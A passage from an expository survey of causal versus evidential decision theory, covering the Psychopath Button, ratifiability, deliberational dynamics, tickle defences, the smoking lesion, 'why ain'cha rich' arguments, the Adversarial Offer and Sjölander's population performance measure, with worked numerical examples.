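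Armendt also questions the intuition that not pressing is the only rational choice. He thinks it comes from stopping deliberation after one step. If Paul concludes that he is a psychopath and decides against pressing, his decision is evidence that he isn't one, and pressing looks attractive again.

According to Armendt, James Joyce replies to Egan that Paul's mistake is acting too soon. Joyce holds that an agent should use all the relevant information it can get for free before it chooses. Paul's discovery that he is inclined to press is free information about whether he is a psychopath, so he shouldn't act until his beliefs take account of it. He then has to keep adjusting them until his inclination gives him no new information, which happens at 1/11.

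On this account, Paul is mistaken by evidentialist standards. His confidence that he won't press may have been reasonable when he walked in, but it doesn't fit his evidence once he has worked out that pressing scores 7.9 and knows that he follows CDT. So Joyce can keep CDT and still condemn an agent who presses while confident that he won't. But this doesn't give Egan everything he wanted, because at 1/11 the two options are tied and CDT still permits Paul to press. Anyone who shares Egan's intuition will find that nearly as bad as CDT requiring him to press.

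Bales (2020), another defender of CDT, argues in *Intentions and instability* that the objection fails if the options an agent chooses between are intentions. Ahmed (2010), though a leading critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases add nothing to any existing case against the theory, so anyone who still accepts CDT after thinking about Newcomb's problem has no new reason to drop it.

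### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test that looks ahead to the belief an agent will have once it has decided. He put it forward in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, to deal with Newcomb's problem within his evidential theory. An act is *ratifiable* if it still ranks first once the agent is certain it will perform it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Suppose the agent has settled on act *a*. The value of any act *b* on that supposition is

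U(*b* | *a*) = sum over states *s* of P(s | a) × U(b, s)

and *a* is ratifiable if U(*a* | *a*) is at least as high as U(*b* | *a*) for every alternative *b*. The formula takes its probabilities from the act the agent has settled on, as EDT would, and then keeps them fixed while comparing the alternatives, as CDT would.

Here is the test applied to Newcomb's problem and to Paul's:

| Act the agent has settled on | Value of that act | Value of switching | Ratifiable? |
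|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Press the button | −89 | 0 | No |
| Don't press | 0 | 8.9 | No |

In Newcomb's problem, the test selects two-boxing, as Jeffrey wanted. Brian Skyrms points out that it can do so only after someone has distinguished the facts the act causes from those it merely indicates. Anyone who has done that could apply CDT directly. Skyrms thinks ratifiability matters more as an equilibrium concept, which plays the same role for a single agent as Nash equilibrium does for several players.

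As with Nash equilibria, there can be too many ratifiable acts or too few. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who rewards people for doing what he predicted, giving 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. If the agent trusts the demon completely, both acts are ratifiable, because switching away from either would bring nothing. An agent that is 90% sure it will perform the first act values that act at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, so under CDT it chooses the first act, as it expected, and settles for the smaller reward.

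The Psychopath Button, Death in Damascus and Skyrms's "mean demon" game have no ratifiable acts. The mean demon fines people for doing what he predicted, 50 for the first act and 100 for the second. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows that it will maximize expected utility, and knows how it will break any tie, then it must be certain of performing a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must be certain that it will take both boxes. In the mean demon's game, there is no ratifiable act, so no coherent set of probabilities fits what the agent is supposed to know about itself.

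If the agent doesn't know how it will break ties, the only probabilities it can assign are 2/3 to the first act and 1/3 to the second, because both acts then have an expected loss of 33⅓. So in some problems an agent can't have complete and accurate beliefs about its own way of choosing, however well it reasons. If rationality required such beliefs, nobody could face the mean demon rationally.

If an agent sees that it has no ratifiable act, Skyrms advises it to ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected utility, even though it expects to regret the choice.

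### Mixed acts

A natural repair is to let the agent randomize. Game theorists do the same when a game has no equilibrium in definite choices. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that an agent with finitely many options always has a ratifiable act, possibly a random mixture, if two conditions hold:

- Randomizing is free. If the agent does one thing with probability α and another with probability 1 − α, its payoff in each state is the corresponding average of their payoffs.
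- Randomizing isn't evidence of anything further. The agent's probabilities for the states, given the mixture, are the corresponding average of its probabilities given each act.

Joseph Halpern illustrates the second condition with a red box and a blue box. An extremely accurate predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box he thinks the agent won't choose. Neither box is a ratifiable choice, but choosing each with a probability of one half is, because the money is then equally likely to be in either. Now suppose the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever he foresees that the agent will randomize. An agent that has decided to randomize would then rather take the red box, because its decision indicates that the money is there. An agent that has decided on either box would still rather take the other, so no act is ratifiable, including randomizing.

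A small charge for randomizing can have the same effect. In the Damascus case, suppose the man has settled on choosing between the cities with equal probability, which costs him a penny. He thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would do better to pick one and save the penny. William Harper accepted that CDT makes no recommendation when no act is ratifiable, because he regarded such cases as pathological. Halpern replies that a charge for randomizing isn't pathological, since people find that randomizing takes mental effort. He also doesn't think rational agents must always choose ratifiable acts, and he accepts that the best act by CDT's standard may bring regret afterwards.

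### Deliberation step by step

Ratifiability tests an act by supposing that the agent has already settled on it. Skyrms also developed a theory of how the agent settles on an act, called *deliberational dynamics*, in which the agent revises its beliefs while it deliberates. Each calculation gives it information about what it is likely to do, which changes its probabilities for the states and therefore the next calculation. Skyrms requires the revisions to "seek the good", meaning that the agent becomes more confident of performing an act only if the act looks better than the agent's current prospects as a whole. With two options, the agent becomes more confident of the one that scores higher.

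Many rules meet this condition. In one simple rule, invented for illustration, Paul raises his probability of pressing by 0.005 for each unit of utility by which pressing exceeds not pressing, and lowers it at the same rate when pressing has the lower utility.

1. Paul begins with a 1% probability of pressing, so his probability of being a psychopath is 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.01 = 0.0189.
2. Pressing is worth 10 − 110 × 0.0189 = 7.92, and not pressing is worth 0.
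3. He raises his probability of pressing by 0.005 × 7.92, or about 0.04. It is now 5%.
4. His probability of being a psychopath rises to 5.4%, and the value of pressing falls to 4.04.

The next three rounds raise his probability to 7.0%, 8.0% and 8.5%, in ever smaller steps towards 1/11. If he reacted six times as strongly, by 0.03 per unit, he would overshoot. His probability would jump from 1% to 25%, fall to zero, rise to 27%, fall to zero again, and so on forever. Armendt notes that agents like the man in Damascus are sure to settle down if they revise their beliefs continuously, or if they revise them in separate steps but react less and less strongly over time. With more than two options, a stable resting point may not exist.

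Philosophers who accept this picture disagree about what it requires. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at the resting point, since such a person would never have had the wrong beliefs. He treats the process of getting there as only an aid to understanding. Joyce holds that the agent should deliberate until she reaches the resting point, if deliberating has no downside. Armendt thinks that CDT gives good advice at every stage, so someone who runs out of time can rationally act on the beliefs she has. Armendt's view is the most useful one for people, because deliberation always takes time they could spend on something else, but it also means that Paul can rationally press the button if he is in a hurry.

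None of them gets Paul all the way to a choice, because his options are tied at the resting point. Joyce says that he should just pick, and Armendt recommends this as a rule of thumb that also saves people from calculating the resting point. It works well in Damascus, where a man who picks by tossing a coin will go to Aleppo half the time, as he believed he would. If Paul tosses a coin, though, he presses half the time, so his belief that he had one chance in eleven of pressing was badly wrong. If he knew that he broke ties this way, he would put his probability of pressing at one half, and pressing would score −40. His belief is accurate only if he presses one time in eleven. Arntzenius has a way to guarantee this, since he identifies having a probability of 1/11 for pressing with performing a mixed act that presses at that rate.

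Even an accurate belief about how often he presses doesn't settle how well Paul does. By CDT's figures, both options are worth 0 to him. Whether that is what he gets depends on how the tie is connected to psychopathy:

- If pure chance breaks it, then 1/11 of the people who press at this point are psychopaths. Pressing averages 0, as CDT predicts.
- If 90% of those who press are still psychopaths, however the tie breaks, pressing averages −89. Someone who presses one time in eleven then averages about −8.1, while someone who never presses gets 0.

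In the second case, Paul is right about how likely he is to press and how likely he is to be a psychopath, but CDT leaves out the connection between the two. An evidentialist will say that this is the flaw in CDT. A causal theorist will reply that CDT is right to leave it out, because pressing doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath.

### Dicing with Death

How serious a further objection is depends on the same question about ties. In 2014, Ahmed added an option to Death in Damascus. For a small fee, the man can pick his city by a coin toss, and Death can't predict the toss. If Death can foresee any choice the man makes for himself, paying the fee raises the man's chance of survival from about zero to one half.

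CDT never ranks the coin first. Suppose the man assigns probability *x* to Death being in Aleppo. Going to Aleppo is then worth 10 × (1 − *x*), and staying in Damascus is worth 10*x*. These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, which exceeds the coin's value of 5 minus the fee.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2017) replied in a blog post, also called *Dicing with death*. He argues that Ahmed ignores what happens during deliberation. A man who follows CDT can't settle on Aleppo, since he would then prefer Damascus, and he can't settle on Damascus either. He seems bound to end up evenly undecided, and something other than deliberation must then tip him one way. How well he does depends on whether Death can foresee which way he will tip. Schwarz separates four cases, in which Death's predictions are perfect and *d* is the fee:

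| What Death can predict | Average payoff with CDT | Average payoff with EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin but not the tie | 5 | 0 |
| The tie but not the coin | 0 (at first sight) | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 (at first sight) | 0 |

So CDT does better than EDT in two cases but worse in the one Ahmed had in mind, which Schwarz examines more closely. If Death can foresee how the tie will break, a man who is undecided between the cities is certain to die. By his current beliefs, choosing either city would give him an even chance of survival, so being undecided isn't a resting point. Nor is being certain that he will toss the coin, because Death would then be equally likely to be in either city, and the man could go straight to Aleppo and save the fee.

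CDT therefore has no resting point in this case, and Schwarz considers whether it should give no verdict. He finds this awkward but not absurd. To weaken the intuition that tossing the coin must be rational, he imagines that the man must give up both arms to toss it. A man who is sure he is about to do so can see that he would have the same chance of survival if he kept his arms and rode to Aleppo. Schwarz adds that deciding to toss the coin comes out best if one ranks states of mind that aren't resting points by how well someone in them can expect to do.

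His reply shows that the objection depends on what Death can foresee, but it doesn't answer the objection in the most important case, where an EDT agent survives half the time and a CDT agent gets no advice. CDT could borrow a further rule to choose among unstable states. This would give the answer Ahmed wanted, but the answer would come from the extra rule rather than from CDT itself.

### Whether self-knowledge makes EDT and CDT agree

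Some philosophers think that the conflict between EDT and CDT disappears for agents that know themselves well enough. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued in the early 1980s that such an agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem even if it followed EDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of an agent that feels a tickle in its little finger exactly when the predictor has filled box B. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, it learns nothing more about the box from its choice, so EDT and CDT recommend the same action.

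People don't get tickles like that, but Eells thought they always have something as good. The predictor must be detecting something that also leads the agent to its choice. If the agent is rational, this can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows its beliefs and desires already has all the evidence its choice could provide. Philosophers call this knowledge a *metatickle*.

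Let *f*₁ be the probability that box B is full given that the agent takes one box, and *f*₂ the probability given that it takes both. The EDT values are 1,000,000 × *f*₁ for taking one box and 1,000,000 × *f*₂ + 1,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking both only when *f*₁ − *f*₂ is below 0.001. With a 99% predictor, the difference starts at 0.98, so the agent's self-knowledge has to remove nearly all of it.

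Skyrms showed that deliberation might not do this. He assumed that the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain of its choice, and that the agent becomes more confident of whichever act EDT currently ranks higher. While the agent is undecided, the gap is wide, so EDT ranks taking one box higher. When the agent is nearly certain of taking one box, the gap is almost closed, and taking both looks better by nearly $1,000. Between these points, EDT ranks the two acts equally and the agent's confidence stops changing. For example, if *q* is the probability of taking one box and the gap is 3.92 × *q* × (1 − *q*), the agent gets stuck when it is about 99.97% sure of taking one box. It takes both only if it began almost certain that it would.

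Simon Huttegger thinks this account misidentifies what closes the gap. An agent could know all its inclinations and still be undecided, and it has no reason to stop examining them just because two acts have the same score. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking for as long as the agent deliberates. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but once the gap falls below the threshold, EDT ranks taking both boxes higher, and the agent eventually becomes certain that it will take both.

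Huttegger's conclusion holds only for an agent that acts with what he calls *integrity*, meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it accepts. If the agent thinks the predictor knows something about how it chooses that the agent can't discover by reflection, the gap may never close, and EDT may keep recommending one box. This restriction is serious because, at Newcomb's stakes, a gap of even a fifth of a percentage point is enough for EDT to recommend one box, and someone who hears that a predictor has a 99% record might well suspect that she has such hidden information.

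Demski reached a similar conclusion for agents that choose mixed acts. His argument assumes that the agent gives every act at least some small probability, that it knows which mixture it has chosen, and that nothing except the mixture affects which act results. The predictor can then foresee the mixture but not the outcome of the randomizing. Since the agent already knows the mixture, the resulting act gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so P(s | a) equals P(s) for every act and the EDT and CDT formulas become the same. The assumption about randomizing is the weakest, because it fails whenever a predictor can foresee the outcome. Demski later became less optimistic about the approach after considering a blackmail problem that his framework couldn't represent, in which causal and evidential reasoning still seemed to lead to different conclusions.

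David Lewis objected that the tickle defence applies to too few agents. He accepted that Newcomb's problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But people can be unsure how strong their own desires are, or act on something other than their beliefs and desires, and a decision theory should provide guidance for them too. Huttegger answers that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that whether people can follow them is a separate question. This is a fair comparison, but it means the agreement he proves is between idealized agents.

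Skyrms uses the nice demon to prove that self-knowledge doesn't always make EDT and CDT agree, even for these agents. An agent who is certain that the demon predicts correctly gives zero probability to a mistake. The agent can't raise that probability while deliberating without exposing itself to a Dutch book, since a bettor could get a bet on a mistake from it for nothing and sell the bet back at a profit after the probability rises. So EDT values the two acts at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. If the agent ends up certain of the first act, CDT values them at 1 and 0, and the two rules rank the acts in opposite orders. Skyrms acknowledges that forbidding agents to start with such beliefs could avoid this result.

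When the two rules agree, EDT has the same problems as CDT. Under EDT, Paul should not press the button because pressing would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath. But if he knew his own mind so well that pressing gave him no new evidence, its value under EDT would be the same as under CDT, 10 − 110 × P(psychopath). An EDT agent that was confident it would not press would then conclude that it should.

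## Comparing decision procedures whose priors differ

Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent face the same problem, and the EDT agent earns more money. The difference could come from their decision rules, their priors or both. The agents may have started with different priors, including different probabilities for their own choices, and Skyrms's nice demon case shows that a CDT agent's choice can depend on those probabilities.

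### Two rooms

An invented case shows how hard it is to separate a decision procedure from its prior. It resembles the nice demon's game, but the predictor is fallible. An agent can enter the left room or the right room. The predictor, who is correct 99% of the time whichever room the agent picks, has already put money in one of them. She put $10 in the left room if she predicted left, or $20 in the right room if she predicted right. The other room is empty.

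Let *r* be the agent's probability of going right. Since it trusts the predictor,

P(predicted right) = 0.01 + 0.98*r*

and the CDT values are

- Go left: 10 × (0.99 − 0.98*r*) = 9.9 − 9.8*r*
- Go right: 20 × (0.01 + 0.98*r*) = 0.2 + 19.6*r*

Going right scores higher only if *r* is above about 0.33.

A CDT agent that is certain it will go left values the left room at $9.90 and the right room at $0.20, so it goes left and averages $9.90. A CDT agent that is certain it will go right values the right room at $19.80 and the left room at $0.10, so it goes right and averages $19.80. Both agents are optimal by their own beliefs and correctly predict their choice and average earnings, but the second earns twice as much as the first.

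EDT values going left at $9.90 and going right at $19.80 for any *r* strictly between 0 and 1, so an EDT agent goes right and averages $19.80. As in the five-and-ten problem, the only exception is an agent that is certain it will go left, which may do so and average $9.90.

The CDT agent that expects to go left, but isn't quite certain of it, would have doubled its earnings either by keeping its rule and starting with *r* above 0.33 or by keeping its prior and switching to EDT. Since either change is enough, it makes little sense to blame only the rule or only the prior.

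### Three tests

Even if both agents start with the same prior, to isolate the effect of the decision rule, the result depends on which prior they share. If each begins by thinking it is 20% likely to go right, then under CDT left is worth $7.94 and right is worth $4.12. The CDT agent goes left, the EDT agent goes right, and the EDT agent averages $9.90 more. If each begins at 50%, then under CDT left is worth $5 and right is worth $10, so both go right and earn the same. A shared forecast also can't be accurate for both agents when they choose differently. At 20%, both are wrong about their own choices, and the EDT agent is further off.

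A second test requires each agent to have accurate beliefs about itself. The EDT agent then expects to go right, with a little doubt to avoid the trap of certainty, and it does go right. The CDT agent can pass by expecting to go left or by expecting to go right, because it will do whichever it expects. It could also be balanced at 33%, but any small shift would make one room look better and move it further in that direction. So requiring accurate self-knowledge doesn't determine how much a CDT agent earns.

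The remaining test is how a rule does across all priors. Among priors short of certainty, EDT always averages $19.80, while CDT averages $9.90 when *r* is below 0.33 and $19.80 when it is above, so EDT never does worse. But "all priors" should also include false beliefs about the predictor. An EDT agent that thinks the predictor foresees only 10% of right-goers values the right room at $2 and goes left. If every belief is allowed, any rule that depends on beliefs will do badly under some prior. Comparing averages across priors instead requires deciding how much each prior counts. If every value of *r* counts equally, CDT averages about $16.53, but nothing in the story supports equal weights.

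| Test | CDT earns | EDT earns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior, 20% right | $9.90 | $19.80 | EDT better |
| Shared prior, 50% right | $19.80 | $19.80 | Tie |
| Each accurate, CDT agent expects left | $9.90 | $19.80 | EDT better |
| Each accurate, CDT agent expects right | $19.80 | $19.80 | Tie |
| Every *r* short of certainty | $9.90 or $19.80 | $19.80 | EDT never worse |
| Every *r*, including certainty | $9.90 or $19.80 | $9.90 or $19.80 | Same worst case |

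These tests suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know how well a rule uses the beliefs it is given should compare rules under the same prior. Someone interested in ideal reasoners should require accurate priors. An engineer choosing a rule for a machine without knowing what it will believe has reason to compare rules under many priors, though she will probably care more about the likely ones.

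### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument from earnings is about Newcomb's problem. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) takes its statement of the argument from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. People who take one box earn more on average than people who take both, and everybody can see this in advance, so CDT commits people to the option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational. The argument is named after a 1981 paper by David Lewis, who imagined one-boxers asking two-boxers why they weren't rich.

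Causal theorists reply that the two groups had unequal opportunities. The two-boxer almost always faced an empty box B, so $1,000 was the most she could get, and she got it. The one-boxer almost always faced a full box and could have had $1,001,000, so she gave up $1,000. On this view, comparing their earnings is like comparing the catches of two anglers when only one had fish in her pond. Evidentialists answer that both groups faced the same predictor under the same rules, and that the boxes differed because the groups choose differently.

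Some causal theorists seem to say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks this misdescribes the predictor, who pays the million to anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. That includes someone who would take one box because he dislikes transparent packaging.

In 2019 Ian Wells used the argument against EDT. As Weatherson describes it, Wells's case has two steps. At the second step, an EDT agent will make a choice that is bad from the standpoint of the first step, according to every plausible theory, including EDT. The agent therefore pays at the first step to prevent itself from making that choice. An agent that expects to follow CDT throughout doesn't need to pay, so it foreseeably ends up richer.

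Ahmed replied in 2020 that this comparison is unfair because the agents aren't in equivalent situations at the first step. One knows it will use EDT later and the other knows it will use CDT, so they have different evidence about something that matters to their first choice. In effect, he objects to giving each agent accurate beliefs about itself and wants both to have the same prior.

Weatherson replies that the agents' beliefs also differ in Newcomb's problem, where the CDT agent expects an empty box and the EDT agent expects a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument against CDT is unfair too.

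Ahmed can avoid this problem, though, because the argument against CDT doesn't depend on the agents having different priors, even if agents who know themselves would have them. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT agent still averages $979,000 more than the CDT agent if both start with the same prior, as long as neither is certain of its choice.

Weatherson also built a case in which the agents have the same beliefs at the moment when their choices differ. Chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Demon has also predicted, with near-perfect accuracy, what Chooser would say for each side of the coin. If this gives Demon no clue, or if Chooser does something unexpected, Demon guesses at random. Chooser's payoffs are:

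| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

Any sensible Chooser says Up on heads. On tails, an EDT agent only needs to compare the two cases where Demon predicted the choice correctly. If Demon predicted Up, hearing Up tells Demon nothing about the coin, and Chooser averages 34. If Demon predicted Down, hearing Down reveals that the coin landed tails, and Chooser gets 44. The EDT agent therefore says Down on tails. But then saying Up reveals heads, so the agent gets only 40 on heads and averages 42 overall.

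Weatherson compares this with a version of CDT by J. Dmitri Gallow. In this problem, Gallow's theory favours the act whose payoffs under each possible prediction add up to the higher total. On tails, Up totals 34 + 40 = 74 and Down totals 22 + 44 = 66. An agent that follows the theory says Up whatever the coin shows, so Demon learns nothing and guesses at random. The agent's average payoff is (40 + 400 + 28 + 40) / 4 = 127.

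The EDT agent loses all of this money on heads, where it says the same thing as the other agent. Weatherson replaces the 400 with a variable *x*. Neither agent's choices change as long as *x* is positive, but the EDT agent ends up richer if *x* is below 60 and poorer if *x* is above 60. So which rule looks better depends on a payoff that has no bearing on the only choice where the rules differ. He concludes that evidentialists can't consistently appeal to riches, not that EDT is false. The case also disadvantages EDT only because the agent chooses after seeing the coin. If it could have fixed its plan beforehand, it would have chosen to say Up either way.

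### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion was long the standard case against EDT. A lesion causes cancer and makes people more likely to smoke, while smoking is pleasant and, in the usual version, harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 10, cancer is worth −100, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer. The lesion affects 80% of smokers, 20% of non-smokers and 30% of people overall. EDT values smoking at 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining at −20, so it recommends abstaining. Most people side with CDT, which recommends smoking because smoking doesn't affect who has the lesion and adds 10 either way.

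In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski argues that the case is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but EDT agents who hold the beliefs in the story don't smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. In a population of such agents, smoking can't be a sign of the lesion, so the 80% figure must come from people who decide in some other way.

An EDT agent that applies this figure to itself therefore has a false belief about agents like itself. If such agents smoke only by accident, and the accidents are unrelated to the lesion, then 30% of those who smoke have the lesion, the same as everyone else. With that belief, EDT values smoking at 10 − 30 = −20 and abstaining at −30, so it recommends smoking. EDT abstains in the original story because of the prior it was given. A critic can still say that a good rule should cope with that prior, as CDT does, but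 this objection is about how EDT handles bad information and doesn't show that EDT would go wrong with accurate beliefs.

Demski therefore designed a version in which EDT chooses wrongly even with accurate beliefs. A factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of its cost. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes.

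| | Smokes | Doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, destroyed | −90 | −100 |
| Smoke-lover, not destroyed | 10 | 0 |
| Other robot, destroyed | −101 | −100 |
| Other robot, not destroyed | −1 | 0 |

The second and third rows never happen, but no robot knows that they can't happen to it, because none of them knows its own type. The part of a robot that calculates expected utilities uses the robot's real preferences. The part that holds its beliefs has no access to those preferences or to the calculation, and can learn about them only from what the robot does.

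Suppose the robots follow EDT and sometimes smoke at random, as an experiment. If smoke-lovers smoked only in experiments, smoking would be no sign of being a smoke-lover, so they would start. If they always smoked, smoking would be a nearly certain sign of doom, so they would stop. They settle in between, and one can work out where from a reader's calculation in the comments. If the other robots smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. About 60% of the robots that smoke are then smoke-lovers, as are about half of those that don't. For a smoke-lover, smoking is therefore worth 10 − 60 = −50, and abstaining is also worth about −50.

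These beliefs match the real frequencies among the robots. Yet the smoke-lovers nearly always give up a pleasure worth 10 and get nothing in return, since the hunter comes for them anyway. A CDT smoke-lover thinks it has a 50% chance of being destroyed whether or not it smokes. It values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes.

Another reader replied with a reversed version of the case. Smoke-lovers now get 10 if they smoke and the hunter destroys them, and −90 if they smoke and survive. Other robots get −100 for smoking, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. A CDT smoke-lover that thinks it equally likely to be of either type values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will destroy it and it will get 10. It therefore smokes, and its prediction is correct.

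Another reader defended CDT's caution, arguing that a robot with no idea which type it is shouldn't take the risk. Both cases depend on a robot that calculates with preferences it doesn't know it has. Demski admits that this is bad design, and that the fix may be to build robots that know what they want rather than to adopt CDT.

### The Adversarial Offer

In the two rooms, a CDT agent could do well or badly depending on what it expected to do. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which no such expectation helps. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are correct 75% of the time, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

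Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds $3 only 25% of the time, so he averages 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT assigns this value to each box, so an EDT agent buys neither.

CDT uses the buyer's probabilities for what the seller has already predicted. Call them *p*₁ for the first box, *p*₂ for the second and *p*₀ for neither. Then

- P(money in the first box) = *p*₀ + *p*₂
- P(money in the second box) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

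The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1. At least one box therefore has at least a 50% chance of holding money. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer buys a box.

The act probabilities affect only which box he wants and how much he wants it. Suppose that when the seller is wrong about a buyer, she had predicted he would buy the other box, and that when she is wrong about a non-buyer, she was equally likely to have predicted either box.

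| What the buyer expects to do | CDT value of first box | CDT value of second box |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly take the first box | −$0.25 | $1.25 |
| Take either with equal probability | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Certainly take neither | $1.63 | $1.63 |

The more confident the buyer is that he will resist buying, the better the boxes look to him. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

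CDT loses money here under a shared prior, under accurate self-forecasts, and from every starting point. In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists can answer "why ain'cha rich?" by saying that the two-boxer makes the best of the boxes in front of her. That reply doesn't help here, because if the seller has correctly predicted which box the CDT buyer will take, the other box holds $3 and the buyer has picked the worst of his three options. Causal theorists can also object to the EDT buyer's choice, since he usually leaves two full boxes unbought, but he loses no money.

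EDT's success depends on how accurate the buyer thinks the seller is. If he thought the seller was right less than two thirds of the time, he would expect his box to hold money more than a third of the time, and under EDT he would buy it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a sure loss by adding an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and her offer on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. He knows he will otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so under CDT he should pay. He could have kept his $0.20 by refusing both offers. An agent that followed EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the problem lies in Tuesday's choice.

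The seller can profit by predicting a CDT agent only slightly better than chance, which weakens the most direct defence, that nobody can predict such an agent well enough to do this. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05 by buying one of the boxes, while she gains an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 per sale. People are at least this predictable in rock-paper-scissors, even though they do best to be random. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that, over about 2.2 million rounds, reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the agent is a deterministic program whose code the seller has read, she can predict it perfectly.

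A defender could instead let the buyer choose his box by tossing a coin whose landing the seller can't foresee. He would then find money half the time and gain $0.50 on average. CDT permits the toss when the boxes tie, but never strictly prefers it. It equally permits him to take whichever box comes first alphabetically, and then the seller can exploit him. She can also discourage tossing by emptying the boxes whenever she sees him toss. The toss then *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT rules it out and the buyer chooses a box without tossing.

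A causal theorist can also accept that the case is possible but reply that such cases are irrelevant to judging decision theories, that buying is the right choice, or that some modified theory can recommend refusing the offer while still recommending taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It is hard to defend buying if the buyer cares about money, because he can foresee that he will soon think he overpaid. The case is also harder to dismiss as irrelevant because someone stands to profit from setting it up.

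### Sjölander's performance measure

The statistician Arvid Sjölander complains that philosophers call one decision theory better than another without saying what "better" means. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents an agent's decision rule, *D*, and its subjective model of the world, *M*, as two separate variables. He then imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to adopt a rule *d*, perhaps through education. The rule's performance is

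E(U(*d*)) = the average utility in the population if everyone's rule were set to *d*

Sjölander uses this measure to compare EDT, CDT and his own rule, *personal decision theory*. He reads EDT and CDT as rules about population averages. EDT evaluates an act by how well people who perform it do on average, and CDT by how well people would do on average if everyone were made to perform it. Under personal decision theory, each agent should maximize the utility that it in particular would get.

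His results depend on two assumptions:

- *Correct models.* Each agent's beliefs are correct about the quantities its own rule uses. For personal decision theory, this means that every agent knows exactly what utility it would get from each act.
- *No direct effect.* An agent's rule affects its utility only through the act it leads to.

Under these assumptions, Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as any rule, such as EDT, that has everyone perform the same act. He also proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any rule at all.

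Sjölander built his framework to keep rules and beliefs apart, but in the second proof personal decision theorists outperform CDT agents because of better information rather than a better rule. Suppose smoking gives 70% of people a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and abstaining does the reverse. CDT agents know only these percentages, so they all smoke and average 0.7. Personal decision theorists know which group they belong to, so they all choose correctly and average 1. If the CDT agents also knew their own group, they could apply CDT within it and average 1 too. If the personal decision theorists knew only the percentages, they would all smoke.

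"Correct" also means correct about the population before the policy-maker intervened. Sjölander's first theorem is that everyone who follows EDT with a correct model performs the same act. Once the whole population has switched to EDT, nobody performs the other act, so the comparison each agent relied on no longer describes the population. The same problem arises in the smoking lesion case, where Sjölander notes that the lesion can influence who smokes only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT.

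His measure is more useful for Newcomb's problem, where the second assumption fails because the predictor may respond to the agent's rule itself. Let Δ be the amount by which a switch from EDT to CDT raises the probability that she predicts two-boxing. CDT performs better if

Δ < (money in the transparent box) / (money that may be in the opaque box)

At the usual stakes, the right-hand side is 0.001. If the predictor is so good at detecting how people decide that switching from CDT to EDT raises the probability of a one-boxing prediction from 1% to 99%, then Δ is 0.98, and EDT averages $990,000 while CDT averages $11,000. If she bases her predictions only on age, sex and education, then Δ is 0. If she then predicts one-boxing for half of the population, CDT averages $501,000 and EDT averages $500,000.

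In both versions, her predictions could be equally accurate for the current population, because people's education might happen to correlate with how they choose. But the policy-maker needs to know what would happen if people changed how they choose, which can't be inferred from a good record.

### Scoring beliefs and rules together

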